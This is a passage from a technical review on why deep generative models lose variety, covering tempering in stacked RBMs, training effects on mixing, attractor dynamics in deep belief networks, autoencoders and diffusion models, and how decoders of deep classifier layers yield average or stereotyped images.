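Desjardins and colleagues tested the method on artificial data made from five patterns of random noise, some common and some rare, with individual pixels changed at random. Each RBM had only 10 hidden units. A single RBM reached a log-likelihood of about −330, while the bottom RBM of a two-layer stack reached −120. Ordinary parallel tempering needed about 50 temperatures to reach −175. One tempering method did slightly better than the stack, at −110.5, but needed 505 chains instead of 10. The results show that sampling in narrow deep layers can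 move well between modes, although these data had only five.

Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Roussel and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerated Sampling with Stacked Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, deliberately made the deeper layers narrower. Their method, stacked tempering, trains the RBMs one at a time, as in a DBN, and then lets neighboring RBMs exchange states. For images of 0s and 1s, the hidden layers had 200, 100, 25 and 10 units. Ordinary Gibbs sampling stayed on one digit, while stacked tempering switched often between the two. The time it took a chain to stop depending on its starting digit fell from about 6,300 steps to 150. Parallel tempering with 1,000 temperatures needed about 1,000 steps, and each step took far more computation.

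In the supplement, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues counted the distinct hidden states at which each layer's probability reaches a local peak. From the first layer to the fourth, the counts were 12,635, 12,560, 3,099 and 68. MNIST has 12,665 training images of 0s and 1s, so the first two layers had nearly one peak per image, while the last had only 68 for both digits. With depth, the representations of images of the same digit also moved closer together, and those of different digits moved further apart.

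Their theory explains why merging helps the chain move. It considers an RBM with very wide layers that learns just two images. When the hidden layer is much narrower than the visible one, or when a strong penalty keeps the weights small, the two images get more similar hidden states. Past a critical point, the states become identical, so there is no longer a barrier between them. With more images, a stronger penalty merges more of their hidden states.

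Too much merging also slows tempering. If the deep representation is too coarse, the RBM below rejects most of the states proposed from it, so tempering is fastest with an intermediate amount of compression.

The most extreme stack in the study modeled a magnet on a 32 by 32 grid. Its top layer had a single unit, which matched the overall direction of the magnet in more than 98% of cases. Flipping that unit could reverse the whole magnet, and the chain stopped depending on its starting direction about 340 times faster than under Gibbs sampling. But the top layer had only two states, so all other variety in the magnet's configurations had to come from the layers below, which kept running their own Gibbs sampling after each swap.

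Such moves are also possible without a deep layer. Bereux, Decelle and colleagues (2025), in *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, exchanged states between versions of the same RBM saved at different stages of training and reported faster sampling than with stacked tempering. Early versions have learned only the broad structure of the data, so their barriers are low. *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2026) notes that parallel and deep tempering can exchange states only between neighboring distributions, and develops a sampler designed to make longer moves in one transition.

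### How training changes the chain

Barriers tend to grow as a model learns. Dabelow and Ueda (2022), in *Three Learning Stages and Accuracy-Efficiency Tradeoff of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, measured the error Δ of a model, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data distribution and the model's. They also measured τ, the number of successive samples from a chain that are worth one independent sample. Across their experiments the two approximately obeyed

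Δ · τ^α ≥ c

with α about ½ in most cases. At this limit, halving the error makes the chain four times slower. The constant c is roughly the total correlation of the data, which measures how strongly the units depend on each other.

A deep RBM is trained on hidden states instead of pixels. If a deep layer disentangles the causes of variation, its units should depend less on each other, so c would be smaller and an RBM could be both accurate and fast. But c is also small when there is little to represent. For example, the total correlation of ten binary units can't exceed 9 bits, whatever they represent. Fast mixing in a narrow layer may therefore indicate good features or missing detail.

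How an RBM is trained matters too. In *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2021), Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane trained RBMs with 500 hidden units on MNIST and other datasets. They compared three starting points for the Gibbs sampling that each weight update requires: the training images (contrastive divergence), the end of the previous chain (persistent contrastive divergence), and random noise. They then generated new digits from random noise, using up to 100,000 rounds of sampling.

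With ten rounds per update, the three methods gave very different results:

- The model trained by contrastive divergence never produced a recognizable digit. A common explanation is that this method makes the training images probable but leaves high barriers around them, which a chain that starts from noise can't cross.
- The persistent model produced proper digits, but only after very long sampling, and with somewhat too many 0s.
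- The model trained from noise produced good digits in the right proportions after only ten rounds. With longer sampling, the digits became less varied and 1s took over.

In the third case, the model had learned to produce its best images after about as many rounds as training had used per update, whether that was 10 or 10,000, rather than learning the right equilibrium distribution. Decelle and colleagues found that this happens once the chain's mixing time exceeds the number of rounds per update. With 10 rounds, the effect appeared after about 1,000 updates, and with 10,000 rounds, it appeared only after about 100,000 updates.

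So a network with one wide hidden layer can also lose variety when sampling runs for a long time, which means that neither depth nor a narrow layer is necessary for the loss. A high log-likelihood on the training data does not prevent it either, since the model that produced no digits at all scored higher than the one that produced good digits quickly.

Persistent training generally comes closer to equilibrium because each update changes the weights only a little. As *Learning Degenerate Manifolds of Frustrated Magnets with Boltzmann Machines* (2025) explains, a chain that was near equilibrium before the update then needs only a few more rounds to get back there. This fails if the chain moves too slowly. In a simulation in *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026), the correct value for the strongest coupling was 1.319. Persistent training with fast sampling gave 1.322, but with slow sampling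 the value rose to 1.670 during training. If we use these values for w² in the two-state model above, the barrier more than triples, so slow sampling can produce a model that is even harder to sample.

Song and colleagues' network, trained with a single round per update, may have had the same problem. A test that Decelle and colleagues used would show whether its chains reached equilibrium. The test starts some chains from noise and others from training images, then checks whether their samples become statistically the same.

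### Whether the two results conflict

The 2012 and 2017 experiments overlap less than they seem to. The deepest layer in the 2012 experiments was the second, which had 1,024 units. The second layer of the 2017 network also produced varied digits. Its stereotyped digits came from the tenth layer, which had only five units, and the 2012 experiments had no comparable layer.

The sampling also differed. Bengio and colleagues followed individual chains, so a slow chain produced a row of nearly identical images. Song and colleagues started a separate chain for every image, so a shallow layer with slow chains could do badly on the 2012 test and still produce varied images in 2017.

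Free movement between classes does not imply variety within them. Stacked tempering is the best evidence that free movement and lost detail can occur together, since its chains switched easily between 0s and 1s with the help of a top layer that had only 68 peaks. But those peaks describe hidden states, and the study did not measure how much images within a class differed when generated directly from that layer.

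Width is another likely part of the explanation. Sampling moved well in ten-unit layers in both tempering studies, so it doesn't have to get stuck in a narrow layer. But a narrow layer has few states, even if the samples are spread evenly over them, as the third hypothesis of 2012 would suggest. No published experiment appears to have varied the width at a fixed depth and measured both mixing speed and the variety within each class.

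Sticking is a less likely explanation for the tenth layer, because barriers grow with the number of units. In the two-state model with w² = 1.67, the barrier makes ten units take only about six times as long to cross, which is negligible over 10,000 rounds. Sticking remains possible, because very large weights could still trap the chain, and the units in the 2017 network did have probabilities close to 0 or 1.

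A stack of RBMs would allow a more direct test. We could generate one set of digits by sampling from the top RBM and passing each state straight down to the pixels, as in a DBN, and another by sampling from the bottom RBM while it exchanges states with the layers above. If only the first set was stereotyped, the cause would be the coarse top layer together with a downward pass that could not restore the missing detail. If both sets were stereotyped, the problem would lie in the bottom RBM's own distribution.

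## Attractor states in generation

When a network generates images by repeatedly updating a hidden state, chains that start far apart can end up producing the same few images. The states they settle into are called attractors. The generator can therefore lose variety that its deep layer still has. Researchers have studied how this happens in deep belief networks, autoencoders and diffusion models.

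### Fixed points, basins and metastable states

A map whose state is a single number can show the main ideas. One example is f(x) = tanh(2x), an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. Starting from 0.5, applying it repeatedly gives 0.76, 0.91, 0.95 and 0.96. Starting from 2 gives 1.00, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.96. The starting values were 1.5 apart, but after four steps the results differ by less than 0.002.

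The value near 0.96 is a fixed point, meaning the map leaves it unchanged. It is also an attractor, because nearby values move towards it. Its basin, the set of starting values that end there, consists of every positive number. Negative numbers end at −0.96. Zero is also a fixed point but not an attractor, since a value starting at 0.1 moves away to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64 on its way to 0.96.

The slope of the map at a fixed point determines whether it attracts or repels nearby points. Close to a fixed point, each step multiplies the distance from it by roughly the slope. At 0.96 the slope is 0.17, so the distance shrinks to about a sixth, while at zero the slope is 2 and the distance doubles. A map is contracting where it brings nearby points closer together. If it contracts everywhere, it has only one attractor. For example, repeatedly applying tanh(0.8x) brings every starting point to zero.

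Gibbs sampling has no exact fixed points, because a random draw can always move the chain. But it can have metastable states, where the chain stays for a long time before leaving. Suppose each step of tanh(2x) also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. From 0.96, the chance of landing below zero in one step is about 0.07%, so the value typically stays positive for hundreds of steps before moving close to −0.96. Studies of random sampling often call these regions attractors too.

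### Cycling through a deep belief network

Tausani, Testolin and Zorzi (2025), in *Investigating the intrinsic top-down dynamics of deep generative models*, looked for attractors in an iterative deep belief network (DBN), whose layers are all trained together instead of one after another. The network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 1,000 units and learned handwritten digits without labels. To generate images, they set a state in the top layer, passed it down to the pixels, passed the resulting image back up, and repeated this for 100 steps. This chain goes through the pixels at every step, unlike the usual DBN procedure, so it may settle on different images than that procedure would.

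They compared three kinds of start:

- A label start uses a hidden state computed from the label of one digit.
- A "chimera" start blends two digits. In the version that worked best for digits, the researchers found the most active units for each of the two and switched on only those that both had in common.
- A random start switches on the same number of units as a chimera start, but picks them at random.

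They made 100 runs for each digit or pair of digits. A classifier then assigned every image to one of the ten digits or to a "non-digit" class, which it had learned from scrambled digits and digits with pieces missing.

The first images from label starts resembled prototypes of the chosen digit, and those from chimera starts resembled mixtures of two digits. After that, runs that started from 0 or 1 tended to keep producing the same digit, which suggests strong attractors. Some other digits faded into shapes that the classifier could not recognize, and some runs switched between digits.

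The non-digit images seem to form an attractor too. When Tausani and colleagues plotted the hidden states along the two directions of greatest variation, runs from several digits, including 4 and 5, converged on one region where the non-digits lay. Runs from random starts reached it quickly. The chimera runs began far from that region, took longer paths and visited more digits than the label runs.

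This drift could result from training. The network learned by one-round contrastive divergence, and a similar method left Decelle and colleagues' RBM unable to produce digits from noise. Such training mostly shapes the model close to the data, so a long run can carry the chain into regions where training had little effect. The non-digits would then show a flaw in the learned distribution rather than what the deep layer retains about digits.

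Tausani and colleagues ran the same experiment on black and white images of faces, using a larger network and four categories: men and women, smiling or not. Runs started from chimeras again visited more categories. The face network almost never produced unrecognizable images, so repeated cycling does not inevitably cause the drift.

### Whether blends and depth add variety

An earlier study gives more detailed figures for a single RBM with 1,000 hidden units. Tausani, Testolin and Zorzi (2023), in *Investigating the generative dynamics of energy-based neural networks*, also ran 100 steps per start and counted how many different digits appeared:

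| Start | Digits visited | Steps spent on non-digits |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 1.78 | 76 (excluding starts from 0) |
| Blend made from a label with two digits active | 2.10 | 25 |
| Blend of the units that two digits share | 2.95 | 12 |

No single run produced all ten digits. Once a run reached a non-digit, it rarely returned to a digit. After 100 steps, the classifier still classified 86% of the runs that started from 0 as a 0, but on average it classified only about 11% of all runs as their starting digit.

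The blends may have helped mainly by keeping the images legible for longer. Runs with the best blend spent about 88 steps on recognizable digits, compared with 24 for runs started from labels other than 0. They spent 3.7 times as many steps on recognizable digits but visited only 1.7 times as many digits, so blending didn't make the chain switch digits more often per legible step.

The 2025 study compared the deep network with a one-layer RBM on digits and faces. The deep network visited more states from every kind of starting point. When generation of digits started from a label, the average probability of moving from one digit to a particular other digit in a single step was 0.016 in the deep network and 0.010 in the RBM. Each digit has nine others, so the chance of switching digits at each step was roughly 14% in the deep network and 9% in the RBM.

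This agrees with the evidence that depth helps mixing, but the difference is modest. Each average has a standard error of 0.002, so the gap of 0.006 is about twice its own standard error. The two networks also differed in more than depth. The deep network had twice as many hidden units in total and was trained differently. It also sampled three hidden layers on the way up and some of them again on the way down, so each step involved more randomness, which could itself cause more switching.

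The number of digits visited also reflects only variety between classes. Tausani and colleagues did not measure how much images of the same digit differed.

Some of the generated images were useful for training. When the digit network was retrained on letters or clothing, it lost much of its ability to represent digits. Replacing half of the new images with digits generated from chimera starts reduced this loss to about a tenth. Digits from label starts helped less, and images from random starts did not solve the problem. The generated digits therefore contained a good deal of what the network needed to distinguish the classes. This does not show that they varied within each class, since a few good examples of each digit might be enough to reduce the loss.

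### Why the first image looks like a prototype

The prototypes at the start of the label runs are partly a result of how the researchers computed the starting state. They collected the top-layer states of all n training images in a matrix R, with one column per image. A second matrix L holds the labels, also with one column per image. Each column has a 1 in the row for the correct digit and 0s elsewhere. They then computed

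W = R L⁺

where L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. The starting state for a digit is W times that digit's label, which picks out one column of W.

With labels of this form, W has a simple meaning. If every digit occurs at least once, the pseudo-inverse is

L⁺ = Lᵀ(LLᵀ)⁻¹

The matrix LLᵀ has the number of images of each digit, n_c, on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The product R Lᵀ adds up the hidden states of all images of each digit, and multiplying by (LLᵀ)⁻¹ divides each sum by n_c. The column of W for digit c is therefore

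(1/n_c) × (sum of the hidden states of all images of digit c)

Generation starts from the mean hidden state of the class. For example, if the training set contained three 7s with the states 110, 100 and 101, generation of a 7 would start from (1, ⅓, ⅓), which is not the state of any of the three images.

So every label run for a given digit starts from the same average, which the network passes down to produce the first image. That image should look typical, though it won't necessarily be the average of the training images, because the decoder is nonlinear and some of its steps are random. Starting from this average, a layer that gives each 7 its own state could produce a typical 7, and so could a layer that gives all 7s a single state.

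A better test of the layer would be to encode many different real 7s and start one run from each. If the first images varied as much as the originals, the layer and the decoder would have preserved the variety. If the runs then converged on the same 7, the repeated updating would be removing that variety.

### Autoencoders that return to their training images

Researchers had already seen convergence of this kind in autoencoders. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) trained autoencoders with far more parameters than needed to reproduce the training images almost exactly. They then applied the map f(x) = decode(encode(x)) repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input.

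For images, the counterpart of the slope is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in each input value affects each output value. Each eigenvalue of the Jacobian at a fixed point gives the factor by which a small difference grows or shrinks per step in a particular direction. The fixed point is an attractor if all the eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, and it cannot be one if any is above 1 in absolute value. If the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.9, ten steps reduce a difference in the first direction to 0.1% of its original size and a difference in the second to 35%.

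A training image that the network reproduces exactly is a fixed point, but not necessarily an attractor. Zero, for example, is a fixed point of tanh(2x), but applying the function repeatedly moves nearby points away from it. For an image with thousands of pixels to be an attractor, the map has to contract in every direction around it, which would be very unlikely for an arbitrary map. Yet Radhakrishnan and colleagues found attractors with many network designs and training methods, as long as training reached a very low error.

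Their largest set of stored images came from an autoencoder trained on 2,000 handwritten digits, all of which became attractors. When they gave it a new digit, one pass could return something close to that digit, but repeated passes ended at a training example. Another network stored 500 small photographs and often recovered one from a damaged copy, even when half the image was corrupted. The researchers also started from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no attractors other than the 500 training images.

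In these networks the endpoints are individual training examples, not averages of a class. The outputs would look stereotyped because the same images recur. Whether any of them looks typical depends on the training set. Other networks in the study had "spurious" attractors, which match no training image.

### Between stored examples and general patterns

Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, studied a wider range of autoencoders and moved the repeated updating into the hidden layer. They start with a hidden state z, decode it to an image and encode that image again:

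f(z) = encode(decode(z))

The difference f(z) − z is an arrow from each state z to the next state, f(z). These arrows form a vector field, and following them leads to the attractors. The same condition as before applies to the Jacobian of f at a hidden state that f leaves unchanged. Decoding such a state gives an image that the autoencoder reproduces exactly.

An autoencoder that reproduced every possible digit perfectly would have no isolated attractors. Each digit's state would be a fixed point, and the eigenvalues would equal 1 in the directions that lead from one digit to another, so differences between digits would never shrink. Real autoencoders tend to shrink them, for several reasons. Penalties on large weights limit how much each layer can stretch differences. Using noisy images in training trains the network to map inputs near an image back to that image. A narrow middle layer limits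 the directions in which the output can vary.

To see what the attractors look like, Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders, with 2 to 512 values in the middle layer, on digits, clothing and small photographs. They started from training images, repeated the update until the result settled, and decoded it into an image. They compared this image with the nearest training image using cosine similarity, which measures how well the pixel patterns match regardless of overall brightness.

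With 2 to 16 values in the middle layer, the autoencoders reproduced new images poorly, and their attractors closely resembled training images. With wider middle layers, they reproduced new images better, and their attractors were less like any single training image and more varied as a set. Fumero and colleagues describe this as a shift from memorization to generalization. Training on less data also made the attractors more like training images.

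However, high similarity to a training image doesn't prove that the network stored that particular image. A typical 1 with no individual features would also score high, because it would closely resemble many of the 1s in the training set. Some of the "memorized" attractors in narrow networks could therefore be prototypes. One could distinguish prototypes from stored images by comparing each attractor with its nearest training image and with the class average, or by checking whether it reproduces an accidental detail such as a break in a stroke.

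The attractors also changed during training. In an autoencoder with 128 middle values, nearly all starts led to one attractor at first. As training continued, the number of attractors grew, the error on new digits fell, and the attractors became less similar to individual training images. Repeated updating would therefore give the most stereotyped outputs early in training, when it would turn nearly every start into the same image.

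Attractors don't always look like typical examples. Fumero and colleagues applied the procedure to the autoencoder inside the image generator Stable Diffusion, starting from random noise. The attractors decoded to textures and geometric patterns without recognizable objects. Stable Diffusion decodes each hidden state only once, so these attractors don't determine how its finished images look. The study also uses attractors to inspect trained models.

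### Why repeated denoising removes variety

Fumero and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the arrows should tend to point towards more probable states, assuming that the map contracts near the data. The idea comes from denoising autoencoders, which learn to remove random noise from images. For a small noise variance σ², the best denoiser F satisfies

F(x) − x ≈ σ² ∇ log p(x)

The term ∇ log p(x), called the score, is the direction in which the log probability of x rises fastest. Denoising therefore makes an image slightly more probable.

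Suppose the data are single numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4, and the noise has variance 1. The best denoiser estimates the original number by multiplying the noisy one by 0.8. If we apply it ten times without adding noise, every number shrinks to about 11% of its original size. All the numbers gather near zero, the most probable value, even though the data contain many others.

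The denoiser has learned the correct distribution, and the loss of variety comes entirely from how we use it. A procedure that always takes the best estimate will drift towards typical outputs, even when the model represents the full variety. To draw varied samples, we have to put the right amount of randomness back at each step. In this example, adding noise of variance 1 before each denoising step and noise of variance 0.8 after it keeps the variance at 4.

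### Diffusion models as associative memories

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it gradually, using a network that has learned the score at many noise levels. *In search of dispersed memories*, first released in 2023, proposed that these models work like associative memories, which recover a stored pattern from a damaged or partial version.

The classic associative memory is the Hopfield network, whose units take the values +1 and −1. It stores patterns as low points of an energy function, and each update moves the state downhill. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) reports that a Hopfield network with N units can store about 0.14N random patterns under its standard learning rule. A network with one unit for each of the 784 pixels in a digit image could therefore store about 110 such patterns. Near this limit the patterns interfere with one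 another, and spurious low points appear, many of them mixtures of a few stored patterns.

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, connect this to diffusion through an energy function for K training images ξ₁, …, ξ_K:

E(x) = −(1/β) log Σ_μ exp(−β‖x − ξ_μ‖²)

The noise variance is 1/(2β), so β is large when there is little noise. This energy describes a model that has learned its training set exactly.

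The one-number example from the beginning of this section is a special case. Put two training examples at −1 and +1. The low points of the energy then satisfy

x = tanh(2βx)

With β = 1, there are two attractors near the examples, at −0.96 and 0.96. With β = 0.4, the only attractor is zero, the average of the two examples. The two attractors merge when the standard deviation of the noise reaches half the distance between the examples. With many images, the attractors for similar images merge before those for dissimilar ones, so an intermediate noise level could turn all the 3s into one average 3 and all the 7s into one average 7, if the images within each class were similar enough. Pham notes that, depending on β, a low point can be an average of all the patterns, an average of several similar ones, or close to a single pattern.

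As generation removes the noise, β rises and the averages split up again. An exact model would end at individual training images, so this calculation doesn't explain why a finished sample would be a prototype. Real networks only approximate the exact score, so they can produce new images, but they can also have attractors that match no training image.

To find such attractors, Pham and colleagues trained diffusion models on digits, clothing, small photographs and pictures of churches. For each of these four datasets they used 38 training sets of different sizes, from two images up to the full collection, and generated four times as many images as the model had trained on. They sorted the results into three groups:

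- Memorized images nearly match a training image.
- Spurious images nearly match another generated image but no training image.
- Generalized images match neither.

Small training sets gave mostly memorized images, and large ones gave mostly generalized images. Spurious images were most common at intermediate sizes. For example, the model repeatedly generated a shirt with a single sleeve, although the training shirts had two sleeves or none. Spurious images are stereotyped in that the generator repeats them, but they need not be typical or average. Pham and colleagues explicitly do not claim that these images are mixtures of training images.

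Another experiment measured basin size by adding noise to a generated image and testing how much the model could remove while still returning to the same image. Memorized images had the largest basins, spurious images had somewhat smaller ones, and generalized images had almost none. A simpler model trained on points from a circle showed the same progression. With 2 training points, the attractors were the points themselves. With 9, new attractors appeared between them. With 1,000, the low points formed a continuous ring, and samples could end anywhere on it.

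A system can have a strong pull without losing variety. In the ring example, points off the ring move towards it but are not drawn together along it. Outputs become stereotyped when the update also contracts the directions in which real examples differ.

The boundaries between the three groups depend partly on judgment, because the researchers chose the thresholds for a "near match" by looking at the distances and sample images for each training set. They also depend on the number of generated images, because an image has to appear at least twice to count as spurious. When the researchers generated eight times as many images as the training set contained, they found more spurious ones near the peak, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Pham adds that wider networks memorized larger training sets before the transition began.

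*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) summarizes this view, describing diffusion models as associative memories when data are scarce and as generative models when data are plentiful. Much of this work comes from the same group of researchers. The work suggests that the repeated images come from having too little data for the size of the network, which is a different explanation from the one based on a narrow deep layer.

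### How an attractor differs from a collapsed representation

In a collapsed representation, the differences between images are gone or nearly gone before sampling begins. With an attractor, the images can have clearly different hidden states, but repeated updates during sampling move those states together or never reach most of them.

Suppose a layer encodes 1,000 images of handwritten digits as 1,000 different states. Its resolution is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The generator's update then moves each state to the nearest of ten attractors, one for each digit from 0 to 9. If the attractors are equally likely, the generated states have an entropy of only 3.3 bits, and a deterministic decoder turns them into ten images. The representation hasn't changed, so encoding the original images again still gives 1,000 states. If the layer's representation had collapsed, encoding them would give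 only ten.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues' digit autoencoder comes close to this example. A new digit could keep much of its individual shape after one pass, so its encoding must have contained that shape. The shape disappeared only after repeated passes. Tausani and colleagues' network gives similar evidence at the level of classes. A simple linear classifier identified the digit from the top layer with 96.8% accuracy, even though generated runs often failed to reach digits or stay near them, and many drifted to non-digits.

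The two problems can occur together. In the 2017 network, layer 10 had merged many images before sampling began, and attractors could have reduced the variety further by making some of the layer's 32 states rare. To tell the two problems apart in a wider layer, one could encode real examples of one digit and measure how much the decoded images differ after 0, 1, 10 and 100 updates. Variety missing at 0 updates must have been lost in encoding or decoding, while any later loss would come from the repeated updates.

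## How a decoder turns a deep state into an average or a varied image

Many training digits map to the same state in the five-unit layer 10 of Song and colleagues' network, and these digits form the state's pre-image. A decoder that outputs their average produces the same image every time it receives that state. A decoder that picks a different member of the pre-image each time could reproduce all the variety of the training set.

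### Why squared error produces an average

Many decoders learn by minimizing squared error. Training encodes an image x as a state s, compares the decoder's output f(s) with x, and adds up the squared differences over all the pixels. Let μ be the mean of the pre-image, E[x|s]. The difference x − f(s) is the sum of x − μ and μ − f(s), and because x − μ averages to zero, the expected error splits into two parts:

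E[‖x − f(s)‖² | s] = E[‖x − μ‖² | s] + ‖μ − f(s)‖²

The decoder can't change the first part, the variance among images that share the state. The second part is zero only if f(s) = μ, so the mean is the best possible output. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, call this mean the "expected pre-image" and treat its blur as a sign of how much of the image the state does not determine.

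Suppose a state covers two equally common images, each with one black stroke of 20 pixels on white paper, and the strokes don't overlap. If black is 1 and white is 0, the mean of the two images shows two gray strokes with a value of 0.5, although neither image has two strokes or any gray. The mean differs from either image by 0.5 at 40 pixels, so its squared error is 40 × 0.25 = 10. A decoder that outputs one of the two images at random picks the wrong one half the time and is then off by 1 at all 40 pixels, so its average squared error is 20.

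The realistic decoder therefore has twice the squared error of the gray one. The same factor of two holds for any state, because a decoder that draws from p(x|s) spreads its outputs around μ as widely as the real images, and the two variances add. Training on squared error will remove any such randomness, since randomness only increases the error.

Absolute error doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the median the best value for each pixel. If the stroke is equally likely to be in any of three places, every pixel is white in at least two thirds of the images, and the best output is a blank page. If 60% of the strokes are in one place, the best output is a sharp stroke there every time. That output looks like a prototype and omits the other 40%.

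Decoders that sample each pixel independently, as deep belief networks do, have the same problem. In the two-stroke example, they would produce two speckled strokes.

### Photographs rebuilt from a classifier's layers

The earliest systematic attempts to decode deep layers of modern image classifiers used AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. It has five convolutional layers, CONV1 to CONV5, followed by three fully connected layers, FC6 to FC8. FC8 holds a score for each of 1,000 classes.

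Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, searched for images instead of training a decoder. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to minimize

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + a penalty on unnatural images

where Φ(x₀) is the layer's response to the original photograph and Φ(x) is its response to the new image. Different starting noise can lead to different images with nearly the same response. From a single set of class scores they obtained five visibly different pictures, and when they inverted the deepest layers' responses to a flamingo, the results contained several copies of the bird or its parts in various positions and sizes.

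The images reconstructed from the convolutional layers were recognizable versions of the photograph that became fuzzier with depth. A follow-up paper, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), found that the last convolutional layers of a much deeper network gave images similar to those from AlexNet's CONV5, even though three times as many layers came before them. So the number of layers below a state is a poor guide to how much detail it retains.

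When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the penalty, the error in matching the class scores fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled anything natural. Most images that produce a given deep state are not pictures of anything, so the decoder, or in this case the penalty, has to make the output look like a photograph.

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each AlexNet layer to reconstruct images with minimal squared error. The error from FC6 was about twice that from CONV5, but even from the class scores, the decoder recovered the right colors and the rough position of large objects. Surprisingly, setting the five highest class scores to zero hardly affected the reconstruction, while keeping only those five removed much of the detail. In FC6, setting every active unit to the same value made almost no difference, so the pattern of active and inactive units contained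 nearly all the usable information.

They then trained AlexNet's weights along with the decoder's, which turned the two into an autoencoder. The errors from the deep layers became much lower. Layers of this width can therefore hold more detail about a photograph than they do in the original AlexNet, which loses that detail because it was trained to classify. Longer training might have removed still more, because neural collapse develops after a network has stopped mislabeling its training images. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) reports that a near copy of AlexNet labeled only 79.5% of its training images correctly.

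### A sharp image is not a varied one

In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) later tried to remove the blur by adding two terms to the pixel error. One compares the output with the original in a classifier's feature space, and the other is adversarial, as in a GAN.

The table gives the errors in pixels and in the features of the decoded layer. An error of 100% is the average distance between two randomly chosen test images.

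| Method | CONV5 | FC6 | FC7 | FC8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, pixels | 71% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| The same search, features | 19% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Decoder trained on squared error, pixels | 35% | 51% | 56% | 58% |
| Decoder trained on all three terms, pixels | 43% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| The same decoder, features | 37% | 48% | 45% | 29% |

As the derivation predicts, the blurry decoder has the lowest pixel error at every layer, although its images look the least real. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of zebra stripes, where a plain gray rectangle has half the error of a perfect set of stripes shifted by one stripe width.

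The mean of a pre-image may also lie outside it. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their newer decoder on FC6 with pixel error alone, the pixel error fell to 46%, but the feature error rose to 79%. In the classifier's features, the blurry image was almost as far from the original as a random photograph would be. These images drifted quickly away from the original when they were repeatedly encoded and decoded, while images from the decoder trained on all three terms barely changed over several rounds. An averaging decoder can therefore push a sampling chain into a different state if the chain passes through the pixels at each step.

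Adversarial training replaces the blurry prototype with a sharp image, but the decoder still gives only one image per state. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered feeding it random numbers as well, so that it could produce several. They explain that this would fail because the training data contain only one image for each list of features and the loss does not reward variety. The decoder could therefore ignore the random numbers and produce the same image every time without increasing its loss.

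### Images that excite a single unit

A deep state can also come from a request, such as "apple", instead of a photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox switched on one class unit in FC8, set all the others to zero and decoded the result with their squared-error decoder. They report that the image looked more like the average of all the pictures in the class than like the stereotypical apple one might expect. For some classes it was hard to recognize anything. No real photograph produces such a state, so the decoder was also handling an input unlike those it was trained on.

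Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues obtained far more realistic pictures by searching for the state. They used an adversarially trained decoder G for FC6 and looked for the list of features h that maximizes

a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖

where a is the activity of the chosen unit and the second term discourages extreme values. They also kept each feature within a range typical of real photographs. They called the method DGN-AM, for deep generator network activation maximization.

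Its images of a given class tend to look alike. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the cardoon, a thistle-like plant. The number of flowers and the viewing angle changed slightly between runs, but nearly every image showed a single plant close up on a green background. Real photographs of cardoons vary much more.

We should expect maximization to produce stereotyped images. If one image excites a unit more than any other, a perfect search will end at that image wherever it starts, even if a million others also excite the unit strongly. The method also favors an unrepresentative part of the class. The generated cardoons closely resembled the nine training photographs that excited the unit most, which were already similar to each other.

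A single best image can also mix things that never occur together. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) points out that a "grocery store" unit must respond to both rows of produce and storefronts. Earlier methods did not account for this and blended the colors, parts and scales of different kinds of picture. The paper proposes synthesizing a separate image for each kind.

Maximization doesn't always produce a typical view either. For some classes, DGN-AM produced patches of fur instead of a whole dog, or a school bus at the edge of the picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues traced this to the training photographs. Only 2% of the school bus pictures and 3% of the tabby cats showed the whole object in a standard pose, compared with 31% of the table lamps and 49% of the bramblings, a kind of finch. When they moved the standard views from five such classes into new classes and retrained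 the classifier, the new units gave standard views. So whether the best image looks like a prototype depends on how uniform the class is, as well as on the search.

### From maximizing to sampling

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* turns the search into something closer to a sampling chain. At each step, it changes the features h according to

h ← h + ε₁(R(h) − h) + ε₂ ∇ log p(c|h) + ε₃ × random noise

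R(h) is the result of decoding h into an image and encoding that image again. Fumero and colleagues used the same loop to find attractors. The first term moves h towards features that real photographs tend to have, the ε₂ term makes the classifier more confident in class c, and the noise spreads the samples out. DGN-AM fits the same scheme, but it has no noise and replaces the first term with a simple pull towards zero.

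The variety of the samples depended heavily on the quality of the first term. When Nguyen and colleagues used a separate network that cleaned up the features without going through an image, the samples were as similar to one another as before. When they instead decoded the features into an image and encoded it again, the chain moved much faster between different-looking images of the same class. If the term's weight, ε₁, was too large, the images became generic and lost the characteristics of their class.

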